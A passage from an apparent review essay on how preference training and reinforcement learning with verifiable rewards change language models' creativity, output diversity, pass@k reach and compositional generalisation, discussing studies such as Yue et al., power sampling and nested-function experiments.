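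This is a small test. If all three models were equally good at writing original poems, the base model would win all four contests by chance about 1% of the time. The contests also picked out the single best poem of 15, so they are weak evidence about the average one. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference.

The result still matters for preference training, because the raters could recognise originality but barely considered it when choosing the poem they liked. Training on their choices would favour pleasant poems even if the raters had no bias towards familiar text. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues more broadly that ordinary people prefer the poems of tuned models because of mode collapse, and that common benchmarks reward popular taste by scoring each output in isolation. The essay presents no new data, and the poetry contest gives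 its claim only modest support.

Expert raters might reward originality more than ordinary users do. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the original expressions in pairs of passages for which readers had already picked a favourite. Expert writers tended to prefer the passage with more of them. Ordinary users showed a weaker tendency, which fell just short of statistical significance. But the experts were comparing human writing with AI writing, while the ordinary users were comparing the output of two AI models, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

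Studies of finished models show a similar divide. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists experiments in which average readers rated AI writing above human writing, in one case above the work of canonical authors. In other experiments it lists, literary experts preferred the human writers. These studies compare AI writing with human writing, not with the writing of base models, so they can't show what fine-tuning changed.

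*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares training stages, but with AI models as the judges. It used 1,389 stories from two model families, written by versions from before and after SFT and DPO. Post-training made the stories more predictable but barely increased the models' tendency to choose predictable stories by the other family when judging. This suggests that a model can write conventionally without preferring equally conventional stories. The results don't show whether human readers would find the later stories less original.

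### More good outputs to choose from

People who ask a model for ideas need several that are both good and different. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified only the kind of input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned results, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on every test.

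Shypula and colleagues found that Llama models trained on preferences or with reinforcement learning produced more programs that were both valid and distinct than base or SFT models did. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those of SFT models, but they produced enough additional valid programs to make up for it. The reinforcement learning group included both models trained with RLHF and models trained with RLVR, so the result doesn't show the effect of each method separately.

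One of their two formulas is flawed because it counts a valid program and a broken one as different from each other. Sixteen copies of one valid program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1, although a user would get only one distinct usable program. Their simpler formula, which divides the number of distinct valid programs by 32, would give 0.03.

They found the same trade-off in stories written to 100 prompts. The post-trained models' stories overlapped more, but their higher quality more than made up for it. That conclusion depends on GPT-4.1 mini, which judged both the stories' quality and their overlap. If it favors the kind of stories the post-trained models write, its judgments would overstate their advantage. Neither test shows that the outputs were original, since a varied set of programs could consist entirely of textbook solutions.

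### Philosophy and the intermediate checkpoint

Philosophy is a harder case because no program can check whether an argument is good and experts often disagree. An August 2026 blog post, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, proposes that the best model for such work may be an intermediate checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. The post is mainly concerned with heavy RLVR rather than RLHF.

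The post argues that RLVR may narrow the range of ideas a model comes up with and can discourage it from admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so training will favour guessing. In philosophy, this habit could produce confident answers to questions that are confused or unsettled. The post also suggests that RLVR makes writing dense and formulaic in ways that hide imprecise claims.

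The post cites OpenAI's o3 as evidence of overconfidence. The model made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But the two models may differ in more than the amount of RLVR, and recalling facts about people is very different from judging an argument.

The post also gives reasons for doubt. RLVR may make models better at checking steps and keeping a long argument consistent, which are both part of research. Training may also only make unusual ideas less likely, in which case better prompts or more samples could recover them. The post therefore discusses using one model to generate ideas and another to criticise them. According to the post, RLVR will probably harm philosophy more than forecasting, since researchers can correct a forecasting model's overconfidence afterwards by comparing its predictions with what happened.

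Choosing a checkpoint is difficult because companies often mix the stages of training. Even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning may have been trained on example answers from models that had already gone through RLVR. Olmo 3's Think model lost most of the variety in its outputs during SFT on such answers, so going back to the checkpoint just before RLVR would restore almost none of that variety.

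According to the post, no known evaluation compares checkpoints on philosophical or conceptual work, so the proposal remains a hypothesis. The post suggests starting with open models that have base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Trained philosophers could grade the reasoning, rather than the conclusion, in each version's best attempt out of many. Some questions would contain a false premise, such as asking why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, when he did not prove this. Olmo 3 would suit this test because comparing its Think and RL-Zero models would help show whether any loss came from RLVR itself or from the example answers.

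## Can reinforcement learning solve problems the base model cannot?

The evidence on this question comes from RLVR, where a program checks each answer, and may not apply to training on human preferences.

### Higher scores, fewer solvable problems

Suppose a test has two problems, X and Y. The base model solves X in 30% of attempts and Y in 2%. After RLVR, the model solves X in 90% of attempts and never solves Y.

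| | X | Y | Average pass@1 | Average pass@7 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.997 |
| After RLVR | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model. With seven attempts, the base model scores slightly higher, and with 256 it almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still fails on Y.

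The training objective doesn't require this loss. At the optimum, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) on every problem. At β = 0.1, that would raise the chance of a right answer on Y from 2% to 99.8%.

In a real training run, the model can still lose the ability to solve Y, because it learns only from its own attempts. GRPO, the usual algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, this happens to Y 85% of the time. Training on problems like X also changes how the model approaches all problems, and if the new approach doesn't suit Y, the model gets little training signal from Y to correct it.

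### Where the base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics, the study compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with copies that other teams had trained by RLVR, without SFT first. The tests ranged from the school problems in GSM8K to the AIME, a hard American competition for secondary-school students.

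The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models known for strong AIME results, started with leads of up to nearly 30% but also lost them.

The results for code and images looked similar. In those experiments, however, RLVR started from models that were already instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning, because running it directly on a base model is often unstable for these tasks. The results therefore show what RLVR adds to earlier post-training rather than to a base model.

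In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. They tried several changes to find the cause. Drawing 32 answers per problem instead of eight helped slightly, which fits the explanation that small groups miss rare successes. In the example, a group of 32 would contain a right answer to Y 48% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of eight. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's also helped a little. The trained model still fell short of the base model at high k after either change, so lower entropy can't be the whole explanation.

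Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is odd because the penalty is supposed to preserve variety. The theory doesn't explain the drop, since a penalty that weak should do almost nothing. The result also comes from a single comparison.

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in their base models. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical answers.

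The perplexity test is weak evidence. It used only two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few unlikely choices can have little effect on it. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five choices, each of which the base model would make 1% of the time. The base model would make all five only once in ten billion attempts, yet the solution's perplexity would be only about 2% higher than if the model were certain to make them.

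Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole curve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at both small and large k. High-k tests can therefore detect new abilities when training adds them. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through RLVR, so the distilled model's abilities may come partly from RLVR on another model.

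### The case for longer training

These runs may have been too short. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which continues RLVR for many more steps, and claimed that it widens the set of problems a model can solve. The most important tests of this claim are tasks the base model fails even after many attempts, because gains on them can't come from making an already common solution more common.

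Longer training might help by making rare steps common enough to combine. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It would take both only once in a million attempts, so training would almost never see the solution. If training on easier problems reinforces the first step until the model takes it 90% of the time, the full solution turns up about once in 1,100 attempts, which is often enough for RLVR to reinforce it. The base model always had some chance of producing the solution, but too small a chance to detect in a practical number of attempts. Separate experiments are needed to test whether models can combine skills in this way.

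NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* repeats the claim but reports that after thousands of training steps the gains shrank, and the model's performance levelled off or even got worse. More steps may therefore extend a model's abilities for a while, but they don't do so indefinitely.

Ordering the training problems is another way to make rare solutions easier to find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, which usually starts with easier problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

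Yue and colleagues don't rule any of this out. Their claim is about the RLVR methods of the time, and they leave open whether a model could eventually overtake its base model with more training.

### What one success in a thousand attempts proves

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

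These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but the AIME sample is tiny. The code results are better evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. If training raised a problem's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two, the base model would fail all of 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time, and solving the problem would look like a new ability. But as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Whether the base model can solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

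A rare solution is useful only if someone can recognise it. If a programmer has good tests, one working program in 1,000 may be enough. A mathematician who doesn't know the answer has to read all 1,000 attempts, and taking the most common answer would discard the right one. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure a model's potential, not its usefulness. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 50% makes a model far more useful, even if the base model could already produce the solution.

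### Learning to present an answer

Some of the improvement at pass@1 has little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model during RLVR on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They used the same features for every saved version of the model to track which ones grew stronger or weaker.

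Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, the marks around formulas and the start of a new step. The ones that weakened responded to connecting words and to the objects and units in the problem.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activity, without any training. The share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RLVR. Accuracy changed only modestly when they ignored the format, so much of the measured gain came from putting answers in a form the checking program accepts. They estimate that this method recovers around 80% of RLVR's gain.

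Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% with 2,000 more training steps, even when formatting was ignored. This partly supports the view that longer training improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that the original model couldn't have solved the newly solved problems.

A separate test of this used another small model and 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong on its default attempt and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so a test made of such problems could hardly have revealed anything the base model couldn't do.

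Format also matters for Yue and colleagues' results. They gave the base models no example answers, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text. Some of the trained models' lead at pass@1 may therefore come from better formatting. This matters less at high k, because one well-formatted right answer is enough for a problem to count as solved.

### Sharpening without training

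If RLVR only sharpens the base model, sharpening the base model directly should give the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using power sampling. This method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Typicality bias has the same mathematical effect among equally good answers, with γ in place of α.

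Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, while a low temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution with algebra or with geometry. Algebra leads to one solution, which has a probability of 40%, and geometry leads to two, which have a probability of 30% each. At a temperature of 0.25, only the probabilities of the first step matter to the choice. Geometry leads there by 60% to 40%, so the model chooses algebra 16% of the time. Under power sampling with α = 4, the choice depends on the probabilities of the complete solutions, and the model chooses algebra 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to one likely solution over those that lead to several less likely ones.

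Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. After repeating this several times, it moves on to the next part.

In the reported results, power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and beat it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems unlike GRPO's training material. It also did much better than GRPO at pass@k. On these tests, much of what RLVR provides seems to be available from the base model, though each answer requires more computation.

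In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied typicality bias, compared power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy of the model they had trained by GRPO. Across this pair of models and two others, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RLVR's gain on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely next token.

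The failure may be partly due to the approximation. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. More rewriting or a higher length limit might have helped. Still, the experiment shows that power sampling, as Karan and Du set it up, doesn't replace RLVR on hard problems.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

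Zhang and colleagues also investigated how many tokens the base model needs from the trained model. Their program runs both models side by side. It uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, and samples from the base model everywhere else. They tested it on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The two models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Borrowing those tokens raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of RLVR's gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three pairs of models.

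Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer, each of which affects what the base model writes next. With this help, the base model's answers were almost twice as long as usual. The experiment shows that the two models' differences are concentrated in relatively few places, but not that the base model nearly had the ability already, because the trained model still had to pick the right token each time.

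One borrowed token mattered far more than most. The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with this word alone produced 35% of the gain, raising pass@1 to 13.2%. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Alright, I" instead, pass@1 was only 11.6%. Separate runs of the unaided base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so the 35% is rough. Still, some improvement from an opening word makes sense, since a few words in an assistant's style can greatly narrow the range of a base model's continuations.

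The later tokens contributed more than the opening, and they are harder to imitate. In one successful answer, the model added two groups of solutions to get 809, and the borrowed word "Wait" then led into a check for solutions it had counted twice. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. About three-quarters of the replacements they examined swapped one ordinary content word for another, rather than introducing a pause word like "Wait". The benefit seems to come from choosing the right word for each point in the solution.

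They also attempted each problem up to 512 times, which allows a comparison at high k. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After RLVR | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the base model only ties it. The base model may also benefit slightly more from lucky guesses, because it gave more distinct final answers in 16 attempts (9.4 on average, against 8.0 for the trained model).

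The two models combined solved more problems than the trained model alone. The combination beat the base model by about as much, but that difference could be due to chance. RLVR had therefore taught the trained model choices that could help solve problems it often failed to solve alone. The trained model's own pass@256 understates the value of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that RLVR created solutions the base model could never write.

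### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also raise its score by writing shorter answers. Developers limit how many tokens an answer may use, both in training and in tests, and an answer that exceeds the limit scores zero however good it was. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separated this effect from the others in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by comparing each model's results on physics and mathematics problems with those of the model its RLVR had started from.

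Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit. Reliability is the gain from getting more of the completed answers right. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model couldn't solve.

Suppose the starting model completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RLVR, it completes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.55, or 16.5 points of the improvement, and reliability accounts for 0.60 × (0.55 − 0.50), or 3 points. Reporting only the two scores would make this look like a large improvement in reasoning.

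At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models often ran out of tokens, and 82% of the change in scores came from how often models finished their answers. Much of the gap closed when the starting models had more tokens. On problems where RLVR had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

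At the limits the developers had used in training, 16 of the 20 starting models already completed at least 93% of their physics answers. Finishing more answers therefore added only 0.2 points on average, while greater reliability added 3.2. Yang checked a sample of 40 problems that the trained model had solved more often than the starting model. On 12 of them, the answers differed only in form or in how the checking program graded them. On 26 others, an AI reader identified the step that made the difference, and a second reader found that step in the starting model's attempts every time. The starting model often wrote the right step but then failed to carry it through.

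### How much reach is there?

Yang counts a problem as out of the starting model's reach if the model completes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. He adds up the trained model's scores on these problems, then subtracts the starting model's scores on problems that the trained model fails by the same criterion. The subtraction is meant to cancel out luck. The resulting measure, reach, was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of his four problem sets.

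A model with a 5% success rate on a problem would fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, so many problems are wrongly counted as beyond the starting model. This makes it easier for the trained models to appear to solve problems the starting model can't, so the low result is more convincing. Yang also looked more closely at 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In most cases, the starting model solved the problem with more attempts, or the difference disappeared when both models tried again. Only five of the 144 held up as real differences in physics.

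Other features of the method could hide reach. It subtracts losses from gains, so a model that gained ten problems and lost ten others would show no reach. The main physics set also contains only problems that one 8B model could sometimes solve, which leaves less room for new successes. On a harder set without this filter, the two models with the most reach were ones whose developers had added hints or partial solutions to the training prompts. Together they had 19 clear wins, of which 13 remained after a closer reading.

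The definition also leaves out problems where the starting model never gets the right answer but hits its length limit at least once. These account for about a tenth of the total gain in most models and about a third in those with tight length limits. Yang counts this gain as a change in behaviour, because the deciding step appeared in the starting model's own attempts in 56 of the 57 cases he examined. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a later version of NVIDIA's long-trained model, but would not raise it above two points for any other model.

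ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five real differences in physics. This modestly supports the claim that long training can help a model solve problems the starting model cannot, although the amount of training didn't predict reach across Yang's models.

All 20 models started RLVR as "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer and had mostly learned to do so from stronger models' solutions. This distillation had already widened what they could solve, and some of the solutions they learned from came from models trained with RLVR. A low reach here means a further round of RLVR adds few new solutions. It doesn't measure RLVR's full contribution since pretraining.

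### What sharpening explains, and what it doesn't

Researchers use "sharpening" to mean either making likely answers more likely, as power sampling does, or making right answers more likely, whether or not they were likely before. Suppose a base model gives one right answer with a probability of 60% and one wrong answer with a probability of 40%. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the right answer to 84%. If the right answer starts at 40%, the same operation lowers it to 16%, while rewarding right answers would raise it.

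This difference may explain why power sampling helped on MATH-500 but not on the AIME. The base model got 71% of MATH-500 problems right, but only about 10% of AIME problems. When a model is usually wrong, favouring its most likely answers will often favour mistakes. RLVR has to work some other way on hard problems, so the evidence for sharpening in the narrow sense is weaker there.

In the wider sense, sharpening fits most of the results. It explains why the trained models' lead shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and why the starting models' attempts already contain nearly all the deciding steps that Yang looked for. But it doesn't explain how the trained model selects which steps to favour. Zhang and colleagues removed problems that duplicated the 2022 and 2023 AIME from the training data, and RLVR still improved the model's results on those years. The model must therefore have learned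 something about choosing steps that applies to problems it wasn't trained on. Choosing steps much better than the base model is a real ability, even if the base model could already write each one.

Sharpening doesn't explain the lost problems either, because training that only made right answers more likely would have raised the success rate on both X and Y. Small groups of attempts and side effects from other problems are reasonable explanations, but the experiments don't show how much of the loss each one causes.

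These studies also don't settle what happens at the largest scale. None of the models they trained or compared had more than 32 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. In Yang's sample, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters showed more reach on physics than any smaller model. But most of the largest model's reach on physics disappeared when a more lenient judge accepted answers in other forms. Most leading companies don't release the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't run the same comparison on them.

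## Does reinforcement learning teach abstract rules that carry over to new problems?

The dispute over pass@k is hard to settle partly because researchers rarely know what a model's pretraining text contained. If reinforcement learning enables a model to solve an algebra problem, the model may have learned a new method or recovered one from a textbook it was pretrained on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing tasks. They teach the model each component skill themselves, hold back certain combinations, and then test the model on those. A model that succeeds has learned an abstract rule for combining skills.

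The reinforcement learning in these experiments is RLVR, not RLHF.

### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way, and gave them names that don't describe what they do. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each character in angled quotation marks.

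A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem nests two, and so on. The order of the functions can change the result. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b». Applying func_15 first gives «a»«a»«b», and func_16 then changes nothing because no two neighbouring characters are the same.

In the first stage of training, the researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the code of each function and had it work out outputs step by step. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting examples, so it could succeed only by memorising what each function did. Training a model on its own correct answers is a form of SFT called rejection fine-tuning.

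In the second stage, the prompts contained only function names. The researchers split the functions into two groups, ran GRPO on problems from one group, and tested the model on problems from the other. They rewarded only correct outputs, and the model received no worked examples.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely helped with nested functions, where accuracy stayed below 25% for two functions and near zero for three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions gave 64% accuracy on new pairs. It also raised accuracy on three nested functions from about 5% to nearly 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two.

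The rule that the model learned is still fragile. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get about 73% of three-function problems and 66% of four-function problems right. Its actual scores were much lower, perhaps partly because the strings were harder, since func_15 alone triples a string's length. An AI model classified more than half of the starting model's answers to three-function problems as ignoring the nesting. After training on pairs, that mistake disappeared, and the most common failure, at 55%, was an error in applying a single function.

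Supervised training on the same pairs, using repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning, did much worse, reaching only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions. One difference is that rejection fine-tuning discards wrong answers, while GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. It may also matter that a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that in another task, rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcut-like steps, a lot of them invalid, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps the model could reuse.

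### From strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice with strings helps with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7.

A model that had learned the basics of Countdown without reinforcement learning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. Only the model trained on pairs made any progress on four-number puzzles, solving about 6%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

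Knowledge specific to strings could not have helped with arithmetic. The model may have learned a general method of breaking problems into steps and using each result in the next step, though the experiment can't show what transferred.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that training taught new skills rather than making existing ones more reliable. On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the lead shrank as attempts increased. But a lead can grow without a new skill. If training raised a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the lead would grow from about 1 point with one attempt to 62 points with 100, and would disappear only after tens of thousands of attempts. The starting model was also an instruction-tuned model with further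 SFT, so the comparison doesn't measure improvement over a base model.

### Is practising the parts enough?

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, two-function problems were enough to get the model to combine functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case where reinforcement learning on composed problems was not enough. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values, and each calculation uses the previous result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

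A likely reason for the difference is how often the model succeeded at the start. Even the model that Yuan and colleagues trained only on single functions got some pairs right, so GRPO on pairs had correct answers to reinforce. It would have none if the model got every long chain wrong. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and first trains the model on composed examples with SFT. Reinforcement learning then substantially improved accuracy on compositions of different depths.

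Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied which skills a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. They looked at two skills, reading facts from the prompt and recalling facts from memory. They invented biographies of people linked by 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and business partner, and put some facts in the training text and others only in the prompt. A question might ask what the business partner of a publication's new chief editor does for a living. To answer, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt, then recall who the partner is and what job they have.

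The test had three kinds of question, all requiring both skills. Some applied a chain of relations from the training questions to different people. Others combined relations from those questions into a new chain. The hardest used at least one relation that had never appeared in a training question, though the model had access to the facts it needed. The table shows the percentage of questions that a small Qwen model answered correctly.

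| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | Unfamiliar relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the two skills separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| SFT on combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SFT on separate skills and combined questions together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

SFT on combined questions produced the best scores on familiar chains and the worst on unfamiliar relations, which suggests that the model had largely memorised patterns. Reinforcement learning did far better on unfamiliar relations with only 12,800 combined questions, compared with about 181,000 for SFT. Models that had learned only one of the two component skills still generalised poorly after reinforcement learning. The training also had to include combined questions, since reinforcement learning on the separate skills left scores at about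 28% on all three kinds of question. Practice on single functions had similarly done little to improve nesting.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new skills when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise amplifies what SFT taught. Part of their evidence is pass@k, where the lead from reinforcement learning persisted at 512 attempts when training began with the separate skills but was gone by 32 when training began with combined questions.

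The results support this conclusion less well outside the hardest test. Across three runs, starting with separate skills gave 48.8% on unfamiliar relations, compared with 31.5% for starting with combined questions. But on new chains of familiar relations, the two approaches scored about the same, at 66.3% and 67.5%. In a small Llama model, starting with combined questions was clearly better on new chains, at 71.5% compared with 58.8%. Reinforcement learning had raised the 71.5% score from 41.0%, a large gain for a case where the component skills were supposedly missing.

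In the last row of the table, SFT on a mixture of all the data reached 43.3% on unfamiliar relations, not far below the 50.9% from reinforcement learning. This also weakens the case that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, and the choice of examples seems to matter about as much as the method.

### Chains, branches and missed steps

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, examined how the structure of a problem affects a model's ability to combine skills. They represented each problem as a dependency graph, in which each point is one use of a skill and an arrow from one point to another means that the second needs the first's result.

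The simplest graphs are chains that repeat one skill, such as inserting items into a list one after another. Harder chains mix skills. A model might start with the list 1, 2, 3, insert 4 at position 2 (counting from zero), delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. In the hardest graphs, the work splits into branches, and the model has to return to results from much earlier steps to merge them.

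The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations, with the same number of training steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. Two other models showed the same pattern on mixed chains. On branching problems, the copy trained on single operations still performed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on whole problems quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. The copy trained on sequences did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply.

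Part of that advantage could come from extra practice, because one sequence contains many operations. But extra practice doesn't easily explain the branching result, since both copies had already mastered the individual steps.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a limit on how often a model can fail a composed task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single-step training problems. C measures how badly those problems cover the steps of the composed task. Each kind of step has a ratio equal to the average number of times it comes up in a correct solution divided by its share of the single-step problems. C is the largest of these ratios.

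If a task has 30 steps and the training problems match them perfectly, C is 30, and a 1% error rate allows failure in up to 30% of tasks. Suppose instead that the match is poor, and one kind of deletion makes up 1% of the training problems but 10% of the steps in composed tasks. If the model always gets that deletion wrong and makes no other mistakes, it would score 99% on single steps but fail about 96% of 30-step tasks. C would be 300, so the formula would allow every task to fail.

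Transfer from composed tasks to their individual steps is easier than the reverse because a model that gets the first step wrong will usually get the whole task wrong. Good results on composed tasks therefore imply that the model can perform at least the kinds of step that come first.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions generated by a program did well on sequences of the trained lengths but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. But training on composed problems brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a skill the model had not practised, such as working in several dimensions or translating a story about clinic appointments into a data structure.

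In Countdown, a model's success also depends on the structure of the solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of unfamiliar shapes. They learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deep, lopsided ones, and continued to struggle with nesting on the right, as in a − (b × (c − d)). A fully abstract rule for nesting would work equally well on either side. Nesting on the right may be harder for a model that writes from left to right because it has to write the outer calculation before it has worked out the inner one.

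### Harder problems, joined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *OMEGA*, a mathematics test based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They wrote 40 templates from which a program could generate new problems with known answers. For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems.

Their exploratory tests use harder problems of the same kind, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practice with an octagon. Results varied widely by subject. In logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% after training on the four easiest levels.

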